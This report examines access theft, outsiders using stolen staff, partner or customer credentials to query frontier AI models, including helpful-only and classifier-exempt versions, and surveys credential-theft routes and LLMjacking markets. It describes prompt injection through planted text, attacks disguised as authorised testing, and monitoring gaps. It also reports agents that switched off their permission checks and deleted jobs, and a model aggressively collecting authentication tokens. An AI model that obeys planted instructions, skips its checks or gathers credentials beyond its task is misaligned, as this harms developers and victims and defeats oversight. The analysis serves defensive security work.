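# Stolen Staff Credentials as a Route to Unrestricted Frontier AI Models

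## How can someone use a model without stealing it?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public uses these models over the internet, with protections against misuse. The developers' own staff often use newer models, or the same models with fewer protections. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which means making a system available only within the organisation that built it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

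An outsider who took over the right staff account in those weeks could have used the model without copying it. This would have been access theft, in which an outsider uses a model through someone else's credentials or a compromised endpoint while the model stays on the developer's machines.

### Weights, endpoints and credentials

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Most users of a leading commercial model never have a copy. They have inference access, which means they can send the model an input and receive its output. The input goes to an endpoint, a network address where a running copy of the model receives requests. Computers there use the weights to process the input, generate a reply piece by piece and send it back, while the weights stay on those computers. An internal endpoint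 works the same way, but the developer intends it only for staff.

A request normally names a model and includes a credential, which ties the request to an account. The server checks whether the credential is valid and which models the account may use, and on what terms. Programs usually send an API key, a long secret string, with every request. People log in with a password, a hardware key or both. A staff credential is any credential that marks a request as coming from an employee or contractor.

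NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as a process in which a person proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or key, bound to an account. The aim is to show that the person is the account's owner, but the check only establishes that they have the authenticator, so someone who has stolen it can pass too.

After login, the server gives the user's browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in so that they don't have to log in again for every request. Under NIST's guidelines, a session continues for as long as the user's software holds a secret such as this token. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, an explanatory note to an older edition, describes the secret as only a single factor, even when the login required two, and relies on its short life and on encrypted connections to limit the danger. NHIMG, a trade site on machine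 identities, warns that sessions already open may survive a password change, so changing the password may not stop someone who has stolen a token.

The help someone gets from a model can depend as much on their account's permissions as on the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one set of weights released under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and at release only a small number of vetted partners could use it. When Fable 5's safeguards detect cybersecurity work, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests of skills like exploit development.

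### Three layers of release safeguards

The protections around a public model come in three layers, and they sit in different places.

The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so any copy of the weights will have it until someone trains it out.

Classifiers are separate programs that run beside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. A user may notice only that a less capable model has taken over the conversation. Developers can adjust the classifiers while a model is in service. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 change to those safeguards cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing.

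Account monitoring works over a longer period. A hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, recounts that Anthropic moved to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason. Staff can then connect the requests and ban the account. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic gives the abusers it tracks their own "Generative Threat Group" designators. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the company has introduced automated misuse monitoring for business customers whose data it does not keep.

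A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Developers train such versions mainly to find out what a model could do for a determined abuser. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic gave people a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview and measured its uplift on virology protocols. Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person, compared with the best alternative the person already has.

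Classifiers and monitoring are separate from a model's weights, so a developer can keep both running on a helpful-only model, or switch either off for particular accounts that use an ordinary one. Mythos 5 is an ordinary model that particular accounts use with some classifiers switched off, though it is easy to mistake for a helpful-only model. It kept its training, and Anthropic found that it responds to requests covered by the company's usage policy much as earlier Claude models do. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models.

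So "unrestricted" is a matter of degree. A thief using a vetted partner's account would still face trained refusals, while one who reached a helpful-only model with its classifiers off would face only monitoring. Monitoring can fail along with the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate its models, a single internal-use setting had turned off both the blocking of biological-weapons content and the logging of flagged exchanges.

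### Four ways to misuse a frontier model

The most familiar way is jailbreaking, in which someone with an ordinary account words a request to trick a public model into answering what it would normally refuse. The request has to get past all three layers. Anthropic judges that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, the blogger thezvi (2026) suspects that a person who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have literally gone around them, by finding a path where they were not running. Weight theft, insider misuse and access theft all use such a path.

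Weight theft means copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems without authorisation. The thief can then run the model where the developer's classifiers and bans don't apply, and can train away its refusals, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Weight theft requires a way to reach the weight files, which inference access does not provide.

A corrupt insider is an employee or contractor who abuses access the company granted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) draws the usual contrast between external attackers, who must get past a company's security perimeter, and insiders, who start with legitimate credentials and knowledge of the systems.

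In access theft, an outsider uses an employee's genuine credentials. Once the server accepts the employee's token, the thief gets access to the same models and the same exemptions from classifiers as the employee, and the logs record the employee's name. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar accounts would miss this. It would have to detect odd behaviour from a familiar account, which is a weak signal at an AI company, where people are paid to ask models dangerous questions.

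The literature has no settled place for this person. *AI Behind Closed Doors* is mostly about access that companies grant on purpose, and notes in passing that access can also arise unintentionally or by force. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) has an example that begins with "a malicious insider using compromised credentials", a phrase that runs two different people together. (The attacker in that example goes on to bypass the model's normal interface and download the weights, so a stolen credential can also be the first step of weight theft. The term access theft covers the cases in which the weights stay put.)

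Delaney and colleagues explicitly exclude outsiders, except those who collude with insiders, reasoning that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That seems right about weights, but it applies much less to someone who only wants answers, since a developer has to let many of its staff query a model all day but very few copy it.

The omission has practical consequences. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report on insider threats under three headings: means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on motive consists of background checks, past security violations and procedures for flagging worrying employees. This evidence concerns only the employee, and a thief using the employee's account may never have been checked. A company could therefore have excellent personnel security and still be open to access theft. Almost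 all the evidence on opportunity also applies to access theft, including how many people can reach each model, whether the company logs every exchange and whether anyone looks for unusual patterns of use.

An invented case shows what the thief gains. Ines, a researcher at a frontier developer, logs in at nine with a password and a hardware key. Through a chat page meant for staff, her account reaches an unreleased model and a helpful-only version of it. By ten an outsider has a copy of her session token, and the company's servers accept it from a second machine. (They need not. NIST's guidelines also allow a design in which the user's software proves cryptographically that it holds the secret, and never sends it.)

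The outsider can now use Ines's account to question both models and to read any of her earlier conversations that the page stores. If staff can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's messages, the outsider can edit it too. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that internal users have this ability.

The thief does not have the password or the hardware key, so they cannot log in again when the session expires or get past any page that requires the key again. They also don't have the weights, so they cannot run the models elsewhere. They can retrain the models only if Ines's account allows it. Delaney and colleagues list inference access, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and access to weights as separate permissions, and Ines may have only the first. The thief also lacks her knowledge of the company, such as which of forty internal model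 names is worth trying. Once the company ends the session, the thief can no longer use the models but keeps every answer saved up to then.

### Borderline cases

Someone who steals an API key from a customer of the developer and sends requests with it commits access theft, because an outsider is using a model through another party's credential. The theft can seriously harm the customer, but it gives the thief only the access the customer had, usually to a public model that anyone can pay to use, with its release safeguards on. Such theft is common enough that there is a trade in it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on attackers who built an AI agent to take over models that other organisations had left exposed. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic has seen intruders use compromised accounts and keys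 against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

A contractor who lends a login to a friend is a harder case, because the credential's owner has agreed to its use. But the company has not agreed, and the contractor had no right to agree on its behalf. The friend is still an outsider using someone else's credential, so this is also access theft, helped by an insider who broke the rules. Discovery is less likely, because the contractor has every reason to keep quiet, while Ines might notice conversations she never had and report them. If the borrower is a colleague at the same firm with a lower level of access, they are hardly an outsider, and the case looks more like insiders breaking their own company's rules.

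Hijacking a vetted partner's account involves no staff credential, but it is much closer to Ines's case than to the customer's stolen key. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview because of its capabilities and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, so whoever takes over a partner's account gets a model that the public cannot have. With Mythos 5, the hijacker would also avoid the cybersecurity classifiers on the public version. In one respect, the developer is in a worse position than with its own employees, because the account's safety depends partly on the partner's security, which the developer does not run.

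In the last case, an employee takes a bribe to run queries for an outsider. The outsider gets the same answers that a copied token would have provided, and the damage may be identical. This is still insider misuse, because the employee sends the requests from their own company account and doesn't share a credential. Shorter sessions and stricter logins would not help against this, but logs of the employee's queries might. If the employee instead gives the outsider the session token, the outsider sends the requests, and this becomes a case of a lent login.

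## What can a staff account or internal endpoint reach?

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. The February date comes from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its test results.

Before giving staff access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour to gain some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. The company had not done this with any earlier model. The review covered what the model might do by itself and did not address who might be using it. In April Anthropic was still developing the safeguards needed for a general release of such models, so its staff had worked with Mythos Preview for weeks before those safeguards were ready.

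Some partners may also have had early access to Mythos. A commentator infers this in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, partly from the risk update Anthropic published in April. If the inference is right, some accounts outside the company were also worth stealing in March.

### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers public models and unreleased ones, including two it calls Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is roughly on a par with the Mythos models, and according to thezvi, Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff use Model 2 and that the company has no plan to release it.

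Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead Model 2 is. It scores about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, with wide error bars, and thezvi equates that gap to about a month of progress. But on CoBench, a test Anthropic built from internal problems its staff had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. From this and Anthropic's description of the model, thezvi presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. That is a guess, and CoBench leaves out tasks that Mythos Preview already does reliably, which makes the comparison with older models harder to interpret.

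The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Someone who reached it through a staff account would therefore be using a model that Anthropic had tested less thoroughly than the ones it sells.

The other developers also have internal models, though less is public about them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this internal period has since shortened, citing three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5. But they acknowledge in a footnote that three weeks is only how long one outside evaluator had the model, and OpenAI may have used it for longer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time. It later described the model it had been testing as a research prototype it had never meant to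 release.

The evidence for Google and Meta comes from an outside evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies. xAI did not take part. The pilot is good evidence that the four companies have such models, but the public can't learn from it which employees can use them.

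### A ladder of access

What a thief can reach depends on the stolen account's permissions. This section sorts the evidence into five levels of access: an ordinary staff chat account, an account exempt from classifiers, an endpoint that serves a helpful-only model, the right to fine-tune, and access to the weights. No developer has published its permissions in this form, and one level doesn't necessarily include the ones below it. For example, an engineer might be able to fine-tune a model but have no access to its helpful-only version.

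**An ordinary staff chat account** mainly gives its holder newer models, either weeks or months before the public gets them or ones the public will never get. These models still have their trained refusals, and some classifiers may also be in place, since Anthropic's August report has a section on blocking classifiers in internal deployments.

Staff accounts also give access to internal documents. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its April risk update because it expected the text to increase the risk of misuse, but made it broadly available to its technical employees. The public version of the August report also leaves out specific weaknesses in the monitoring of internal use. If Anthropic shares the full version as widely, many staff accounts can open a description of what its monitors miss. Restricting access to such documents may then matter as much as restricting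 access to the models.

**An account exempt from classifiers** gets answers that the classifiers would otherwise block, chiefly on biology and cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off biological classifiers for Anthropic's contractors was for internal use only, so some staff accounts presumably run without them too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a scenario the company considered, in which an exempt agent with broad internet access reads text planted by an attacker and starts working on the attacker's biological-weapons task. Anthropic thinks this path is extremely unlikely to give a weapons programme meaningful help. Part of its argument is that anyone who could hijack agents this way could already make money more easily by using ordinary agents for free computing, and nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale.

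This is a reasonable argument about planted text. It offers much less comfort about stolen credentials, which people already trade.

Some people with exempt access work outside the AI companies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity classifiers off. The institute's accounts therefore belong on this rung too.

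**An endpoint that serves a helpful-only model** gives access to a model without the trained refusals. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview card that the versions of a model that exist during training include a helpful-only one that "does not include any safeguards". Anthropic uses this version when refusals would spoil a measurement. Most of the results in the card come from the final snapshot of the ordinary model, which is the last copy saved during training.

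Delaney and colleagues list three uses of the helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The virology trial compared people using it with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and people with no AI help. Anthropic also tested how well the model could evade safeguards and whether it could run influence operations. It used a helpful-only version again in its influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1.

These tests imply that people other than those who trained the model can send it requests. The researchers who run the evaluations need access, and participants in the virology trial needed it at least during the trial. Delaney and colleagues write that insiders at frontier companies "may use or develop" such variants, but all their examples are Anthropic's.

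**Fine-tuning rights** let the holder change the model. Someone with these rights over an ordinary model could train away its refusals, creating a helpful-only version without needing permission to use the official one. At least some Anthropic staff must have these rights, because the company deliberately trains misaligned models to check whether its monitoring catches them.

A model that the thief has altered may also stay on the company's servers after the stolen session ends, and the harm continues if other staff or systems rely on it. But a training run takes time and computing power and leaves a new model behind, so it should be easier to notice than a conversation.

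**Access to the weights** would let a thief use the model without the company's servers, but it is the permission a single stolen account is least likely to carry. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights and makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Both measures should hinder someone who has taken over one employee's session. How much is less certain, because Anthropic lists ten such controls and has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Delaney and colleagues say developers should also keep track of who can reach the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

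There is public evidence of internal access to advanced models at four companies, and of running models without classifiers at two. For the other three of the five kinds of access, the clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic, perhaps only because Anthropic has published more.

### What a coding agent brings with it

Much of the internal use of models is now by coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them read files, run commands and change code. An agent needs credentials for the systems it works on. In the simplest arrangement, it has the permissions of the employee who started it.

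Suppose Ines, the researcher from the earlier example, has connected an agent to her team's code repositories and to the system that schedules experiments. A thief who takes over the agent's session does not have to log in to either, because the agent already has access. The thief can ask for what they want in ordinary language, and needs less inside knowledge because the agent can search the repositories without being told how they are organised.

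A thief's access depends on exactly what they stole. An API key by itself gives access to a model, but not to Ines's repository credentials, which may be stored on her laptop or in the online workspace where the agent runs. To use those credentials as the agent does, the thief has to take over the running session or the machine it runs on.

What a stolen account can reach depends on the company and the employee's job. Delaney and colleagues write that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to sensitive systems, including training infrastructure, safety evaluations, model weights, security controls and private code. At Anthropic, Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into production, so agents with access to that code are unlikely to be rare.

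In one session in 2026, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check whether the August report was honest, and opened the company's code, Slack channels and internal documents to it for the purpose. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. There was nothing improper about this, and the model made some useful criticisms. But an outsider in control of that session could have used a very capable assistant to search a large part of the company's written knowledge.

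Companies also seem to be giving agents more autonomy as the models improve. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post about the document of the same name, quotes Anthropic as saying it often gave the model "greater affordances" (more tools and permissions) than earlier models, with less frequent human interaction. Employees who are used to leaving an agent alone for hours are less likely to notice when it starts following someone else's instructions.

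An agent can also reach more than its user intended. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it was not logging this employee's AI use and so has no record to confirm this.

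Nobody had broken in, and the company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their checks. But a thief using the same session would also have had access to the cluster and little chance of being seen.

Agents may collect credentials that nobody gave them. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mentioned "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A list of what Ines is allowed to use could therefore omit credentials her agent has collected.

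### What outsiders don't know

The public does not know how many people at any frontier developer hold each kind of access. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies organise internal deployment, and Anthropic's risk reports have since filled only part of it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people at each level, including those who can use models with reduced safety filters. They propose sharing most of this information with regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider. The numbers might therefore stay private even if every company adopted the proposal.

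The closest thing to a published count of people with exempt accounts is the roughly 50,000 contractors who were accidentally exempted between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. According to a later Anthropic risk report quoted by The Next Web, the company's first risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A count of exempt accounts published that month would probably have been tens of thousands too low, because a developer can only report access it knows it has granted.

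It is also unknown whether contractors can reach helpful-only models. Anthropic uses outside workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Some of that work may plausibly involve a helpful-only version, but this is speculation. A few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and thezvi describes their conversations as unrestricted. The Next Web reports only that the model was running without its biological classifiers. Neither account establishes that it was a helpful-only version, and an ordinary Mythos Preview would still have had its trained refusals.

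It is also unclear how long helpful-only snapshots stay available after testing ends. This could make a large difference to the risk, because an endpoint kept up for convenience is exposed to account thefts long after one built for a two-week trial would have been shut down. After the July 2026 disclosure about its research prototype, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and removed researchers' access to it. But that was a response to an incident, so it is little evidence of what routinely happens to test versions.

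Outside reviewers have seen more than the public has, but mostly in documents. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. In its earlier pilot, METR received nonpublic information about how all four participating companies use their models internally. The companies can therefore share at least some of this information with people they trust, and the number of people who can use each model would not obviously be harder to share.

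## How do outsiders obtain model access, and what do they do with it?

AI developers publish little about attacks on their staff, so the best figures on how intruders get hold of accounts come from companies in general. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated in 2025.

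Neither report counts thefts of model access. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's report, and a gang trying to lock a hospital's files behaves differently from someone trying to query an unreleased model. The figures are a fair guide to which weaknesses are common, but they don't help much in predicting who would target an AI developer.

### Routes to a working credential

The closest match is probably Mandiant's separate count of cloud intrusions, which SecurityWeek reports, because models usually run on cloud systems. The table compares it with the two general counts.

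| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phone calls and other personal deception | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Phishing (for Mandiant, email only) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Another organisation's systems | no comparable figure | 5% | 17% |
| Malicious insiders | excluded | 6% | 14% |

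Software flaws rank first in both general counts but last in the cloud column. Intruders into cloud systems mostly deceived someone, used a valid credential, or came in through a supplier or an insider.

**Phishing and impersonation** work because people assume that a caller or sender is who they claim to be. Email phishing has declined steadily in Mandiant's cases, from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while phone calls have become the second most common way for attackers to get in. In the phishing exercises that Verizon analysed, the median success rate was 40% higher for calls and texts than for emails.

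Attackers can take over an account by tricking someone other than its owner. One group in Mandiant's cases called help desks, posed as employees, and asked for password resets and changes to the second login factor. Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, could lose her account this way without making any mistake.

**Password-stealing malware**, also called an infostealer, copies the credentials it finds on a computer, often including session tokens. Servers accept these secrets as evidence that a user owns the account, but after an infection the thieves have them too and can use or sell them.

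Credential abuse used to be the most common way for attackers to get in, by Verizon's count. Security Point Break (2026) notes that credential abuse fell to 13% partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (deception built on an invented story) separately. The 13% also covers only the first step of an intrusion. Attackers abuse credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a commentary from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards.

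SpyCloud, which sells protection against leaked credentials, highlights another Verizon finding, that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate for companies that were not hit by ransomware.

**Keys left in public code** are a more mundane problem. A programmer writes an API key into a program while testing it, assuming only colleagues will read the code, then later publishes the program and forgets the key is there. *Industry reports*, from the password-manager company Passwork, puts the number of secrets leaked on the public code site GitHub in 2025 at 28.65 million. Companies take a median of 94 days to clean up such leaks, according to Verizon data covered in Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

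Attackers search for such keys in bulk. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets. The table has no separate row for leaked keys because Mandiant counts them as stolen credentials.

**Flaws in shared sign-in systems** can expose many accounts at once. Companies often have staff log in to every internal application through one central service. If that service checks logins incorrectly, an outsider may get into all of the applications without stealing a password. Neither annual report counts these flaws separately. They are probably a small share of the total, because the three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all in other kinds of business software. But attackers can have a long time to use one, since the median time to fully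 fix a critical flaw was 43 days in Verizon's report.

**Compromised suppliers** are a risk to a company when they hold tokens for its accounts. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Mandiant's figure is much lower, at 5%, at least partly because the firm counts only intrusions that began with another organisation's accounts or infrastructure.

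In one of Mandiant's cases, a group broke into a software supplier, took the login tokens of many of its clients, and used them to download the clients' code, which contained more keys. Anthropic describes a similar theft in which intruders collected over 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

**Contractors** and other remote staff may not be who the company thinks they are. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers, who try to stay undetected and collect a salary for as long as possible. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* reports that North Korean applicants used around 15,000 stolen identities to get remote technical jobs. The company issues these workers their accounts, so they are more like corrupt insiders than access thieves, but any background check was on someone else. Properly vetted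 contractors can also be a weak point, as the few who obtained a key to Mythos Preview showed.

**Bribery** can lead staff to hand over credentials they are expected to protect. Mandiant found evidence of criminal groups paying employees or contractors for their corporate logins, though it doesn't say how often. Stricter login checks may not stop this because the owner, as with a lent login, is cooperating and can help the buyer pass them.

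### Attempts on AI developers and their staff

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter, which it suspected was based in China, had sent OpenAI employees spear-phishing emails, which target specific people. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached malware that would have given them control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters do not cover.

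This is good evidence that a capable group thought OpenAI's staff were worth attacking. It doesn't show what the group was after, because control of an employee's computer could have led to model access, but equally to research or business secrets.

Ordinary criminals have had more success with OpenAI's accounts on X. In September 2024 scammers took over the company's newsroom account and advertised a fake cryptocurrency. Futurism reported that this was the fifth takeover of an OpenAI-linked account in about two years. Earlier victims included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Four of the five takeovers promoted the same fake token.

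An X account gives no access to OpenAI's models, and the scammers seem to have wanted only to reach the accounts' followers. The takeovers are therefore weak evidence about the company's internal security, but they show that senior people at a frontier developer can lose control of targeted accounts to the same kind of scam more than once.

A case in Anthropic's September report is much closer to access theft. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms began targeting the AI industry. The attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that caused the system to reveal its API keys for several model providers. The attacker then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model.

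Anthropic reports that the attacker tried to reach an unreleased model in more than a dozen different ways and that all of them failed. The stolen keys belonged to customers, and the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems. So at least one criminal has deliberately sought access to an unreleased model without, as far as anyone has reported, trying to copy its weights. The failure is less informative than the attempt, because Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed.

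Anthropic writes that some groups look for access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, whose security the developer doesn't manage.

### The market in customers' accounts

There is far more evidence about stolen customer credentials, and researchers have studied their use since at least 2024. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using stolen credentials to run large language models (LLMs) at someone else's expense.

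Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Over several months of monitoring, researchers detected more than 85,000 requests, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the content was role-play, most of it sexual. Some people used stolen access because their provider had banned them or they lived in a country under sanctions. One, a student in Russia, wanted help with a university project on chatbots.

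Sysdig estimated that an attack using the best models of the time could cost the victim over $100,000 a day. In its annual review, Sysdig (2024) mentions a victim who lost $30,000 in three hours.

The sample over-represents careless users. Sysdig could read prompts only from accounts with prompt logging turned on, and it saw some attackers check for logging and either avoid those accounts or turn it off. Anyone planning a serious crime would have more reason to check, so the true share of dangerous use may be higher than in the sample.

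Sysdig also saw attackers try to switch on models the victim had never enabled. A thief may therefore be able to reach more models than the account currently uses. The same would be true of a staff account with permission to grant access.

Microsoft's legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139 reveals more about the sellers. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. Some members wrote software to exploit the accounts, and others adapted it and supplied it to users, often with different tiers of service and payment.

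Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants got around the safety measures on its image-generation service and made thousands of harmful images. Of the seven end users the complaint describes, four made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, and the other three did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. A tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the services had over 3,500 users. That figure may be unreliable because some of the tips came from suspected members trying to shift the blame.

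By 2026, session tokens were on sale as well as keys. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Okta, which sells sign-in software, of infostealer data that someone released on the messaging app Telegram on 2 August. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI providers, along with dozens of valid API keys. For companies such as Google and Microsoft, the researchers counted general login tokens, so the number that would open an AI service is probably lower.

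Kirk found resellers offering AI access at discounts of up to 70% to 90%. Many buyers presumably want to save money, but Okta thinks it highly likely that people in China are also using the market to get around restrictions on American models. The victims pay for the use of their hijacked accounts, and one organisation was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

Some of this cheap access comes from fake accounts rather than stolen ones. Resellers register the fake accounts in bulk and sell the free credits they come with. One such service had nearly 900 active users. Other sellers cheat their customers. Anthropic describes a group that advertised discounted Claude access, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

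Attackers also use stolen accounts for further break-ins. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using only stolen API keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic notes that a stolen key saves the attacker money and makes the activity look like the work of the key's owner.

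The most detailed account of one attacker comes from the research group OpenAnalysis (OALABS). In June 2026 it studied files from a server that an intruder had been using to attack other companies. The server's owner had discovered the intrusion and saved the attacker's working directory. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the files included over 1,000 sessions with AI coding agents, including the attacker's prompts.

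OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces the attacker's stolen Claude installation to a software developer who had been using it for website design. An intruder compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it on 16 February. The logs contain work by both the developer and the attacker. Other stolen Claude installations were stored in the same directory, so the attacker probably used stolen installations regularly.

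The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker often gave Claude vague instructions, leaving it to work out the details, and presented the attacks as authorised security testing. Claude raised only nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex one, though both were running models at least a generation old. The attacker also asked for estimates of what the stolen data was worth, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone was paid.

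### From customer accounts to staff accounts

The methods used to steal access from customers carry over almost unchanged to employees. A session token copied from an employee's computer, for example, can work just as one copied from a customer's does. The copied Claude installation also resembles the case in which a thief takes over Ines's coding agent. The attacker who copied the installation got a working agent and months of its owner's session records. At a frontier developer, those records could describe unreleased research.

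Staff credentials are not stolen on the same scale as customer credentials. Infostealers collect credentials from whichever machines they infect, so data from several thousand machines will include logins for many AI customers and perhaps none for a frontier developer's employees. Developers also have few staff accounts and can require stronger login security for them than for public accounts. The risk from contractors falls somewhere in between, because they can number in the tens of thousands and many may work on computers the developer doesn't control.

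Criminals could still steal a staff credential by accident, along with many others. They might then notice it, because some criminals test what they have stolen and grade it for resale. Someone other than the thief can also end up using it. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, one group gained entry and another carried out the rest of the attack. The median time before the second group had access was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The handoff was often this fast because the first group's malware automatically installed the second group's.

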